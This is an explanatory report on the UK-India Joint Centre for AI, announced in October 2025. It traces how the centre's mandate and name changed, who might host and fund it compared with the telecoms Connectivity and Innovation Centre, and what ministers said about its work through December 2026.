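# The UK-India Joint Centre for AI

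## What the two governments announced and what the centre is for

The UK-India Joint Centre for AI is a bilateral body for work on artificial intelligence. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister of the UK, announced it in Mumbai on 9 October 2025. Very little about it is public. The UK Government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), which the two leaders issued that day, gives the centre's mandate in a single line: "advancing responsible and trustworthy AI across health, climate, fintech, and engineering biology". The line doesn't mention a budget, host institution, director or opening date. The list of the visit's outcomes on PMINDIA, the Indian prime minister's official website, includes the centre's title but no description.

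Understanding the centre's purpose requires comparing that line with three earlier texts in which the two governments planned a joint AI centre, one from July 2024 and two from July 2025. Both the name and the stated purpose changed over that time.

### The Technology Security Initiative

The Joint Centre belongs to the Technology Security Initiative (TSI), a framework for British and Indian cooperation on new technologies that both governments consider strategically important. David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, launched the initiative in New Delhi on 24 July 2024. The TSI covers seven areas: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. Ministers presented it largely as a growth policy, despite its name. Lammy's remarks in the launch announcement, the UK Government's *Foreign Secretary meets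 Indian Prime Minister Modi*, are about innovation, jobs and investment.

The two countries' national security advisers coordinate the initiative. They choose its priorities, and their deputies review progress every six months, according to the UK Government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024). The deputies first met in London at the end of January 2025, according to *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative*, an article by Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) for the think tank Carnegie India. The article traces the arrangement to a similar scheme that India and the United States began in 2023, which British officials had found attractive. In the spring of 2026 the British adviser, Jonathan Powell, visited Delhi to discuss the initiative's next phase with his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, according to Daily Excelsior's *India-UK tech partnership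 will secure supply chains, UK Parliament told*.

Below the advisers, each area has its own ministries. Under the 2024 factsheet, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were to handle AI through an existing forum, the Strategic Tech Dialogue. The British part of this arrangement may be out of date, because by October 2026 Jonathan Reynolds was Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to IANS's *India, UK explore cooperation in space, civil nuclear energy and emerging technologies* (2026).

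Chaudhuri and colleagues were not convinced that these arrangements had a clear purpose. Senior officials had told them that the TSI was for breakthroughs rather than everyday cooperation, but they found no clear explanation of why the two countries were pursuing it. They thought that officials were driving it more than politicians were, and warned that it might become another science partnership like those both countries already have with several others. They were writing five months before the Mumbai announcement, but their worry also applies to the Joint Centre. Work on responsible AI in hospitals or banks may be valuable, but it looks much more like ordinary research cooperation than like the "moonshot" projects the article recommends.

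### From a proposal to an "establishment"

The July 2024 factsheet proposed a "joint Centre for Responsible AI", with British and Indian experts from universities and industry. The governments wrote that a study by four universities, then nearing completion, would supply "building blocks" for creating the centre, but they did not yet promise to open it.

Responsible AI is work to make AI systems fair, accountable and reliable in use. Much of it concerns bias. A system that learns mostly from one group's records may make more mistakes about everyone else, and its users may not notice because its average accuracy still looks good. The UK Government factsheet lists a small programme on this problem, with joint contests to detect bias, a platform on which researchers could build and test remedies, and a conference on AI bias. The governments also wanted their rules for AI to fit together better.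 The 2024 plan went beyond responsible AI from the start, as the same list includes trade missions, exchanges on uses of AI, and a report by experts on where the two countries should collaborate.

A conference followed in Bengaluru in February 2025, though it may not have been the one on bias. Accounts of its theme differ. *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025), an ANI report in The Tribune, says the British government credited the conference with advancing responsible AI in a statement on the TSI's first anniversary. Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026) reproduces a later debate in which Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP, called it a conference "on AI opportunities". Neither account includes any outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether the conference influenced the design of the centre.

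The next two texts date from 24 July 2025, when Modi was in the UK to sign a trade agreement. In the anniversary statement, as ANI reported it, establishing a joint centre to promote "trusted" AI innovations was still an aim of the TSI. The second text, India-UK Vision 2035, is a ten-year programme that the two prime ministers endorsed that day. The full text on PMINDIA names a "UK-India joint centre for AI" and gives it a broader role than any other document of the period. The centre is to boost economic growth and promote both trusted "real world" innovations and the "widespread adoption" of AI. The entry then makes a commitment to open-source tools, which anyone may inspect and reuse, for British and Indian businesses to build on. It does not mention bias or responsibility. Vision 2035 also added a yearly review of its implementation by the two foreign ministers.

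On 22 September, late in the eleven weeks between Vision 2035 and the Mumbai summit, the trade minister Chris Bryant answered a parliamentary question about the TSI's progress (Parallel Parliament, *Technology*, 2025). He gave a £7 million telecoms research programme as his example of an achievement and did not mention an AI centre.

In paragraph 9 of the joint statement, the leaders "expressed happiness at the establishment" of the Joint Centre, and PMINDIA's copy has the same wording. The safest reading of "establishment" is that the two governments had decided to create the centre, because the other evidence that an organisation existed by 9 October 2025 is weak. Starmer did not name the centre when he spoke to the press that day and referred only to "new commitments on AI" (Starmer 2025, *PM press statement from Mumbai*). Six months later Aldridge, an MP who had just visited India to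 study the partnership, told the House of Commons that the governments had "agreed to establish" it. He also described it as a centre for AI in telecoms and telecoms security, which is the remit of the Connectivity and Innovation Centre (CIC), a separate body in the same paragraph of the joint statement. His confusion of the two suggests that the Joint Centre had little public profile.

### The four fields

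The October mandate names fields, which makes it usefully narrower than the one in Vision 2035. It does not include projects, so the uses of AI below are only illustrations, not projects of the Joint Centre.

Lung cancer screening is a good example from health. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, cited it as a recent use of AI in the National Health Service in an interview with ANI (webindia123, *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships*, 2026). Such software marks suspicious spots on a chest scan for a doctor to check. A concern for responsible AI is whether it misses more cancers in some groups of patients than in others. A partnership between Britain and India could study whether a system trained on British scans works as well on Indian patients.

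Weather forecasting is one possible climate application. The 2024 factsheet already lists a weather and climate science partnership among the joint programmes that use AI. A forecasting model trained on decades of observations can predict, for example, heavy monsoon rain over a district several days ahead. It is least reliable for rare and extreme events, when people need it most, because the historical record contains few of them.

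In December 2026 the British company Disseqt AI won support for a pilot with the Indian financial technology firm CRED to try out ways of stress-testing and monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. This pilot is closer to the Joint Centre's mandate than the other illustrations, but it belongs to a different scheme, the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), describes the TSI as the centrepiece of the two countries' technology partnership and does not mention the Joint Centre.

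Engineering biology means designing cells and biological molecules for practical uses, such as making medicines or materials. An AI model trained on the sequences of many known proteins can suggest changes to an enzyme that might help it survive heat. Researchers then make the altered enzyme and test whether it tolerates heat better. Trustworthy AI here would mean, among other things, knowing how often such predictions fail in the laboratory.

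### The loss of the word "Responsible"

Between 2024 and 2025, the name "Joint Centre for AI" replaced "Centre for Responsible AI". Neither Vision 2035 nor the October joint statement explains the change or mentions the earlier name. It is fairly safe to infer that both names refer to the same project, since each is for a joint AI centre under the TSI.

The governments may well have become less interested in governance and more interested in getting AI into use. The bias programme and the aim of compatible rules were prominent in the 2024 text on AI, but neither is in the 2025 entries on the centre. Growth and adoption took their place in July 2025, followed by four sectors of application in October. Successive AI summits since 2023 had also moved from safety towards deployment and competitive advantage, according to techUK (2026), the trade body of the British technology industry.

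Officials may simply have shortened the title. The word "responsible" reappeared in October 2025 in the centre's mandate, though not its name, as one would expect if nobody had meant to drop the idea. Other names in these documents also vary. On 24 July 2025, the CIC was a "Connectivity Innovation Centre" in Vision 2035 and a "Connectivity and Innovation Centre" in ANI's report of the anniversary statement. A planned guild for the critical minerals industry has one name in the joint statement and another in the list of outcomes from the same visit. The change in the centre's name is therefore not enough on its own to show that priorities changed.

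The wording of the mandates is better evidence, and it supports a moderate change of emphasis. The 2024 factsheet also had commercial aims, and Lammy had presented the whole initiative as a source of growth. But the specific work on governance disappeared. The factsheet included things the two countries meant to do about bias, whereas the October 2025 texts used the words "responsible" and "trustworthy" without attaching any tasks to them. BISI's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, an analysis by a British think tank, took the planned Centre for Responsible AI as a sign of both countries' commitment to safe and ethical AI. That was a reasonable conclusion from the factsheet. The 2025 texts support that conclusion less well, because they leave open whether the centre will study the risks of AI in these fields or mainly help companies to sell it there.

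### Responsible AI and AI security

On either reading, the Joint Centre's mandate is about particular sectors and does not describe a body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The British government uses "AI security" for work on the gravest risks from such systems, including misuse by criminals or hostile states and loss of human control. A body doing this work needs access to developers' models, often before release, and staff who can probe them for dangerous abilities. The mandate mentions neither access to models nor dangerous abilities. Even in the more detailed 2024 plan, the governments intended only to test remedies for bias. That plan used the word "safe" in a general aim for AI, but the October mandate does not use it.

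Both countries have other institutions for this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether frontier models could, for example, help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. When the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias, the central subject of the 2024 proposal.

The division is less sharp in India. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the Indian government announced in January 2025, works through a network of research institutions and is interested in fairness and bias as well as safety. It could well overlap with the Joint Centre, but India was planning it as a separate body. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) records that in December 2024, five months after the TSI proposal for a joint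 centre, Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator.

In an interview with ANI in Delhi in December 2026, Narayan listed semiconductors, the adoption of AI in chosen sectors, and AI security as separate areas of work with India. His British examples of adoption were health care and financial services, which match two of the Joint Centre's four fields. He said the two countries could "do a lot more together" on AI security, but webindia123's report of the interview does not connect this with the Joint Centre.

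The centre's work could overlap with AI security. Engineering biology is one of the areas where AI security specialists fear misuse, since a model that helps to design a useful protein might also help to design a harmful one. A centre with a mandate for trustworthy AI in that field could take up this problem without stretching its remit far. It would still be studying one application of AI, which is different from judging whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

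## Who hosts the centre and who pays for it

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no host or budget for the Joint Centre. These details may still have been published, because the searches did not cover the places most likely to have them: the funding calls of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the UK; written answers in the UK and Indian parliaments; and the websites of MeitY and its IndiaAI programme.

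Other administrative documents do narrow the possibilities, starting with four universities that had a part in planning the centre.

### The universities behind the proposal

According to the UK Government factsheet, the four universities behind the 2024 study are the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and the universities of Southampton and Oxford. The study was meant to produce "specific outcome-orientated recommendations", but it has not been found, so it is not known who wrote it, what it proposed or whether the governments took its advice.

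The four universities contributed to the study, but the factsheet does not give any of them the role of host, which would involve employing people, holding grants and accounting for the spending. There is even less reason to consider the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, a host, because the factsheet mentions it in a separate item, as an example of a British centre that might cooperate with Indian institutions.

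The study may have grown out of talks in 2023. On 3 November that year, the day after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended, British and Indian experts met at the Royal Society in London to discuss responsible and trustworthy AI. The British government supported the meeting, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, co-chaired it. Neff's account of attending, *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), quotes the organisers' aim to "work on a potential UK-India partnership". The trade body techUK also took part in two UK-India working groups on responsible AI before the TSI began, according to its article *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative*, which treats the joint centre as an eventual aim. Neither account mentions the four-university study, so the connection is a guess, though Hall's post at Southampton makes it a reasonable one.

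Southampton and IIT Madras were working together soon after the factsheet came out. Southampton's Gopal Ramchurn runs Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research network, and IIT Madras has its own Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). In September 2024 the two bodies held a four-day "sandpit" at Neemrana in India. British research funders use sandpits to start new projects. Researchers from different fields form teams, develop ideas with mentors and present them to a panel. The topic at Neemrana was how the diverse populations of India and the UK could drive responsible AI, according to the event brochure from RAi UK (2025).

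The day after the sandpit, the two bodies and IIIT Delhi, a technical university, held an invitation-only workshop in New Delhi. RAi UK's notice, *Responsible and Trustworthy AI Workshop* (2024), describes it as part of the TSI. In its next annual report, RAi UK (2025) reported two joint research projects with CeRAI.

Southampton and Madras seem the most likely hosts, though this is a guess. They had advised on the centre, they already had joint projects, and at least one of their events came under the TSI. However, RAi UK's annual report covers events after the Mumbai announcement, and its summary of the network's links with India includes CeRAI but not the Joint Centre. If the network had just become the British half of a centre announced by two prime ministers, the summary would probably have included it.

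CeRAI is also easy to confuse with the Joint Centre because its name is almost identical to the one in the 2024 proposal. IIT Madras opened it in May 2023, more than a year before the TSI existed, and Google contributed $1 million, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). CeRAI and its funding are not part of the two governments' project.

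CeRAI is a "virtual" centre, according to its entry in the sandpit brochure. The Joint Centre could work the same way, with researchers staying at their own universities and meeting for shared projects. It might then never have a building, and its "host" would be whichever institution administered the grants.

### Which departments are responsible

DSIT, MeitY's partner under the 2024 factsheet, was still responsible for AI in June 2026. IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026) reports that on 18 June India's High Commissioner in London, P. Kumaran, discussed AI cooperation with Emran Mian, the department's most senior civil servant.

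About a month later, Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as prime minister, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. The UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where DSIT's work went. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. Telecoms moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The fact sheet does not mention the Joint Centre or the TSI.

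The Cabinet Office now seems the UK department most likely to be responsible for the Joint Centre. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet are responsible for AI. The Cabinet Office and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, jointly published the December 2026 announcement of AI pilots with Indian companies.

There is also a case for BIST. It handles research and innovation, so the Joint Centre fits better there if it is mainly a way of funding research. BIST's secretary of state, Jonathan Reynolds, also represented Britain at a meeting of the India-UK science and innovation council in October 2026, opposite India's science minister, Jitendra Singh (India Education Diary's *Dr Jitendra Singh and United Kingdom (UK) Minister Jonathan Reynolds advance India-UK* (2026)). Narayan works across both departments,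 according to Times Higher Education, so the same minister may answer for the centre either way. The choice of department matters more to officials, since one of the two has to fund the centre.

MeitY is the obvious candidate on the Indian side, but any Indian contribution could come from more than one ministry's budget. Engineering biology is one of the centre's four fields, and the 2024 factsheet assigns India's part of that work to the Department of Biotechnology.

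The break-up of DSIT could have delayed decisions about the Joint Centre, since someone new had to take over any plans its officials had made. But it can't explain why the governments published so little in the nine months before the break-up.

### The £24 million for telecoms

The Connectivity and Innovation Centre (CIC) shows how much two governments can publish about a joint centre once they have settled the details. On 10 October 2025, the day after the Mumbai announcement, the departments in charge, Britain's DSIT and India's Department of Telecommunications (DOT), issued a notice titled *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025). An accompanying UK government web page of the same title lists the industry partners.

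| | Joint Centre for AI | Connectivity and Innovation Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | No sum in the joint statement | £24 million to begin with, from both governments together |
| Duration | Not stated | Four years |
| Funders and delivery | Not stated | British and Indian governments, through UKRI and the Department of Telecommunications |
| Industry partners | None named | BT, Ericsson and Nokia, among others |
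| Themes | Responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, fintech and engineering biology | AI in telecoms, satellite and airborne networks, telecoms cybersecurity |
| Launch document | One line in the joint statement of 9 October 2025 | Joint notice from the two departments, 10 October 2025 |

As far as the published documents show, none of the £24 million is for the Joint Centre. Readers could easily assume that some of it is, because AI is one of the CIC's themes. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the statement, *India and United Kingdom released joint statement including commitments on technology*, could add to the confusion. It describes the CIC and its funding, then adds that "the initiative also supports" the Joint Centre. Readers could easily take "the initiative" to mean the CIC.

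The sum averages £6 million a year between the two countries, and the notice doesn't give each country's share. The money will pay for applied research among existing centres, partnerships between universities and companies, shared testbeds (places to try out new equipment and software) and work on technical standards. So the CIC, too, relies largely on existing institutions. BT, Ericsson and Nokia plan to contribute directly to the research, but the government's page doesn't give an amount.

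UKRI would be the natural British funder of a research centre, but it had probably not committed any money to the Joint Centre by October 2025. *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*, UKRI's account of the visit and the best evidence about British funding, doesn't mention the centre. It covers two other schemes. One is the CIC, which UKRI launched through its engineering research council and its innovation agency, Innovate UK. The other is InnoXchange, a programme of exchanges between British and Indian start-ups and the incubators that support them, which Innovate UK leads with India's Department of Science and Technology. UKRI may have committed money to the Joint Centre since then, or a government department may be paying for it directly.

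The difference between the two centres goes back to the 2024 factsheet. For telecoms, the governments named the bodies that would support a joint research programme: UKRI, the UK's International Science Partnerships Fund, and two Indian departments. They also named laboratories in each country that would work together. For AI, they named universities but no funder. By the Mumbai summit, the AI centre apparently had only a study, while the telecoms partnership had a £7 million research programme and officials who had already worked out how to fund research jointly.

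The governments may never have meant the Joint Centre to have its own budget, and may have planned to pay for its projects out of existing schemes. That would explain the missing sum, but it would also make the centre hard to distinguish from the two countries' other work on AI. For example, besides the pilots, the December 2026 announcement launched a contest for British and Indian students to build "practical, responsible AI tools", which the two governments are running with an Indian company, Eros Innovation. Like the pilot with CRED, the contest is close to the centre's mandate but is part of a separate scheme.

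### Stable money and a reason to spend it

Chaudhuri and colleagues saw funding as a weakness of the whole TSI. Their article draws on interviews in London and New Delhi and on a closed discussion with sixty officials, scientists, funders and investors. They concluded that such partnerships need long-term, stable funding and a shared approach to risk. They urged funders in both countries to find ways to support joint proposals in all seven areas, but did not estimate the cost.

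The CIC answers this criticism well in telecoms. Four years is long enough to hire researchers and finish a substantial project, and calling the sum "initial" leaves room for more. The CIC also answers their other complaint, that nobody had explained what the TSI was for. The two departments argue in their notice that 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, will take shape technically and commercially over those same four years. That gives both countries a reason to spend now, while they can still influence the standards.

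The governments have not given a comparable reason for the Joint Centre, or explained why Britain and India should work together on these four fields in particular. There is a decent argument for working together, though the governments did not make it in the joint statement. The researchers at Neemrana started from the differences between the two populations, and a medical system that works in both countries has passed a harder test than one that works in only one of them.

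Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested that the UK and India build AI computing infrastructure together, combining British research with India's ability to make chips cheaply. A centre for responsible AI in hospitals and banks would cost far less, so stable funding ought to be easier to arrange.

In July 2025, three months before the summit, techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) published *Securing the Future* (2025). They complained that the £7 million of public money for telecoms research had gone to early-stage work, mostly in universities, and asked for a funding plan with more emphasis on products. The two bodies wrote the report after four months of feedback from their members (techUK, 2025), so it is likely to favour companies.

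None of the report's five core recommendations concerns an AI centre. The closest is a proposal to explore a centre in India modelled on Britain's Catapults, a network that provides research facilities and technical help to companies bringing new technology to market. The proposed centre would serve all the technologies in the TSI and help British firms that struggle to find Indian partners. That model suits the Joint Centre's mandate to get AI into use. It suits work on bias less well, since a company has less reason to pay for a study that may show its product failing some of its users. Public funding therefore matters more for the "responsible" half of the mandate than for the commercial half.

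The two industry bodies also wanted the governments to agree on targets for the TSI each year and check them every quarter. They proposed that one lead researcher from each country share responsibility for the more ambitious targets. Under that rule, the Joint Centre would have at least two named people an MP or prospective applicant could ask about its budget.

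## What ministers have reported since the announcement

The Joint Centre has no publicly named director, so the public has to rely on ministers for information about its work. British and Indian ministers met several times in 2026, but only Kanishka Narayan is known to have credited the centre with any work. He did so in a parliamentary debate on 28 April and gave no details.

### The AI Impact Summit in February 2026

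India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi four months after the Mumbai announcement. David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, and Narayan led a delegation of British companies and universities. The UK government's pre-summit release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth*, describes additions to a £58 million programme called AI for Development. These include an observatory for responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia and a computing hub for African developers at the University of Cape Town, neither of which is a bilateral project with India.

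The British High Commission held a reception for over a thousand guests on 19 February. Its account, UK Government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026), doesn't name the Joint Centre. Lindy Cameron, the high commissioner, said that new British and Indian innovations were "already changing the world" with the TSI's support, but didn't identify any.

Narayan met India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, the next day. They reviewed a research and innovation agreement that the two countries had signed in April 2023, before the TSI existed, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK’s AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026). Daily Excelsior's *Dr Jitendra holds bilateral talks with UK Minister Kanishka Narayan* describes AI as a main subject of the meeting. It is unclear whether the Joint Centre came up. Singh was not the obvious person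 to discuss it with, because the 2024 factsheet assigns AI to MeitY, not his ministry.

### Narayan's claim in the April debate

Dan Aldridge opened a debate on the TSI on 28 April 2026 in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. MPs raise subjects there and a minister answers, but they don't vote.

Narayan, answering for the government, told MPs that "we have already delivered several joint AI innovation projects" through the Joint Centre, in "priority areas such as healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance". He said the centre "will also play a cross-cutting role" by helping other TSI sectors, including telecoms and digital infrastructure, to adopt AI safely. Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* has the full speech. The debate is in volume 784 of Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and a passage shortly after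 these remarks is at column 304WH.

Narayan's claim is the best evidence that the Joint Centre has done anything. British ministers must give Parliament accurate information and correct their mistakes, so his claim deserves more weight than the same words in a press release. Narayan did correct his speech the next day, changing the funding figure for the second phase of a critical minerals observatory from £1.5 million to £1.8 million, as Parallel Parliament records. He changed nothing else in that passage and did not correct his remarks on the Joint Centre. That is only slightly reassuring, because the claim included no names or numbers and so left very little to check.

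According to Narayan, the Joint Centre, which has no published budget, had already delivered several projects, but he did not name a project, a partner or a sum of money. By contrast, he told MPs that the Indian technology company Mastek was creating 200 jobs in Britain, 75 of them apprenticeships. He also gave the £24 million figure for the CIC and described its research as still to come.

It is unclear what he meant by "delivered", a word he used loosely elsewhere in the speech. He said the TSI was "already delivering" in biotechnology and health technology, and his examples were a visit by small British companies to Mumbai and Hyderabad and a letter of intent on technology for women's health. By that standard, a delivered project might be a prototype that a British and an Indian company had demonstrated together. The timing also suggests the work was small in scale. Less than seven months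 had passed since the Mumbai announcement, which is enough for a few short pilots but hardly enough to invite research proposals, choose among them and finish the work.

Narayan's claim does not fit what Aldridge had said earlier in the same debate. Aldridge had described a centre for AI in telecoms that the governments had "agreed to establish", and Narayan did not correct him. The telecoms role that Narayan described makes the two accounts a little easier to reconcile, but he described it as a future role and spoke of the CIC separately.

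Aldridge also praised the TSI for emphasising governance as well as innovation, and wanted the two countries to share expertise on "safety and bias testing", according to Westminster Brief. This proposal is close to the 2024 plan for a Centre for Responsible AI. In his reply, Narayan did not mention bias or address Aldridge's hope that a new £500 million British investment in sovereign AI (AI capacity under national control) would be linked to the partnership.

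No MP asked Narayan which projects he meant. He spoke last, and the debate ended with his speech.

### What the projects might have been

A short search in early December 2026 found no source that attributes a project to the Joint Centre. The search did not cover answers to parliamentary questions in either country, and a minister may have listed the projects there.

The closest match is the UK-India Collaborative AI Innovation Programme for Social Impact, which the UK government and The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, organised under the TSI before the Delhi summit. The University of Leeds' *Professor Subhajit Basu plays key mentoring role in using AI* describes how it worked. British and Indian organisations developed and tested practical uses of AI, while mentors questioned them about regulation and the institutions that would have to use the results. Selected teams then gave short private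 demonstrations. The assessment covered how ready each project was for use, how strong the collaboration was, how clear the social benefit was and how well the team had handled responsible AI. The mentors' comments helped decide which teams were shortlisted for a showcase.

The table compares the programme's fields with the Joint Centre's original mandate and with Narayan's list.

| Field | Joint Centre's mandate, October 2025 | Social impact programme, before the February 2026 summit | Narayan's list, April 2026 |
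|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | No | No | Yes |
| Engineering biology | Yes | No | No |
| Education and skills | No | Yes | No |
| Public sector | No | Yes | No |

The programme covered four of Narayan's five fields, one more than the October mandate did. It took place at most a few months after the Mumbai announcement, and "joint AI innovation projects" fairly describes what the teams made. But the university's account does not mention the Joint Centre, and almost any government would list health, climate and finance as uses for AI. The similarities are reason to ask whether the programme was the centre's work, but not enough to conclude that it was.

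If Narayan meant this programme, the Joint Centre may be mainly a label for AI activities that the High Commission or a contractor organises under the TSI. If he meant other projects, the two governments have given them little publicity, which is odd for work intended to encourage others to adopt AI.

Little can be inferred from Narayan's omission of engineering biology. He introduced his fields with "such as", so he was giving examples, and engineering biology is the hardest of the original four to explain in a short speech. His mention of energy and agriculture is more significant, because if the centre really had projects in those fields by April, it was already working beyond the mandate in the joint statement.

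### Meetings between April and October

Powell and Doval, the two national security advisers, met for talks in Delhi the week before the debate. Narayan told MPs that they had agreed that the TSI's next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth". He did not connect this agreement to the Joint Centre, but it favours the commercial half of the centre's mandate and could influence its work. Responsible AI research could still fit, since a bank, for example, has good reason to prefer a system tested for bias. However, researchers might now have to justify that work by its value to business.

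On 4 June the foreign ministers, S. Jaishankar and Yvette Cooper, held the first annual review of Vision 2035 in Delhi. Vision 2035 includes the Joint Centre, so the review was a natural occasion to report on its progress. News On AIR's *EAM Dr S Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper review progress* (2026) reports that the ministers were satisfied with progress on "various initiatives" under the TSI, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security* (2026) reports that they explored opportunities in AI. It is unclear whether they discussed the centre, and their general satisfaction with the TSI does not show that the centre, which is one part of it, has made progress.

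At that meeting, the two sides concluded a memorandum of understanding to set up another joint body, a Regional Maritime Security Centre of Excellence, which will help countries around the Indian Ocean build up their capacity. A similar memorandum for the Joint Centre would answer many of the open questions about it, but the December search did not find one.

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, so one of the two leaders who announced the Joint Centre has left office. There is no evidence that British policy towards the centre changed as a result. Narayan was AI minister before and after the handover.

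The India-UK Science and Innovation Council, which reviews scientific cooperation between the two countries, was due to meet in India in April 2026, according to Daily Excelsior. The news site Odisha Diary reported that the council met in October instead, with Singh and Reynolds attending. It is not known whether the council discussed the Joint Centre.

Singh and Reynolds also held bilateral talks on 12 October, but IANS's report of the talks does not name the centre. They mostly discussed space and civil nuclear energy, with AI among several other topics. Singh brought two officials from India's Department of Science and Technology, and Reynolds brought the high commissioner and his department's most senior civil servant. Neither delegation included anyone from MeitY or the Cabinet Office, the most likely parent bodies of the Joint Centre.

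### The AI Adoption Accelerator and the December visit

Narayan returned to India in December for a five-day visit to Mumbai and Delhi. On 3 December he announced the first winners of the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, which pairs British AI products ready for sale with Indian companies willing to try them. The four winners were chosen in a competition in the style of *Dragons' Den*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

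Disseqt AI's pilot with CRED, on testing and monitoring AI agents, is one of the four. The Cabinet Office describes the others as follows:

- Exception, a company in Edinburgh, will work with Infosys on AI agents for regulated sectors such as finance, where they could cut operating costs.
- Vortex IQ will work with HCL Technology on a tool that finds "revenue leakage", which is money that a company has earned but fails to collect.
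- Network Science will build a secure "enterprise brain" that connects more than 100 of a company's systems to several AI models. The announcement gives its partner as "HLC Technology", probably a misprint for HCL.

The announcement gives no budget or duration for the pilots. In each one, a British company supplies the technology and an Indian company tries it out. This fits the priority on business that Powell and Doval had agreed in April, and it is closer to export promotion than to joint research. Two of the pilots involve finance, one of the Joint Centre's fields, but none is in health, climate or engineering biology. The Cabinet Office does not name the Joint Centre in the announcement, so the pilots should not count as its work.

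The centre's omission from the report of the October talks means very little, because those talks were mainly about other subjects and involved other departments. Its omission from the December announcement means more, because that announcement was about British and Indian cooperation on AI. It even mentioned a student hackathon that would not take applications until the new year, and it came partly from the minister who had credited the centre with several projects in April. If those projects had produced results that the government wanted to advertise, this announcement was a good place to do so.

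The omission suggests that by December 2026 the Joint Centre was not a prominent part of the British government's case for the partnership. It can't show that the centre was inactive or that Narayan's claim in April was wrong. Press officers write about what is new that day and often leave out unfinished or dull work. After the break-up of DSIT, the people who wrote the announcement may also have had no connection with the centre.

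In his interview with ANI the same day, Narayan said he thought the two countries could do "a lot more together" on AI security because they trust each other. This was a hope for future work, and he named no programme, institution or funding for it.

Narayan said Britain wants to bring the G20 countries together to agree on technical standards for enforcing limits on AI, and to learn from India's time in the G20 presidency, according to webindia123. He saw common ground between Burnham's statement about humans remaining in control and the Indian government's policy. He also mentioned post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, as a shared interest.

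Narayan's speech in April gave the Joint Centre a future role in the "safe adoption" of AI, but neither it nor these remarks show that the centre will work on AI security. In telecoms, safe adoption means, for example, making sure that a phone network keeps running when the AI system managing its traffic makes a mistake. Engineers can do that without testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, and Narayan has not said that the Joint Centre will do such tests.
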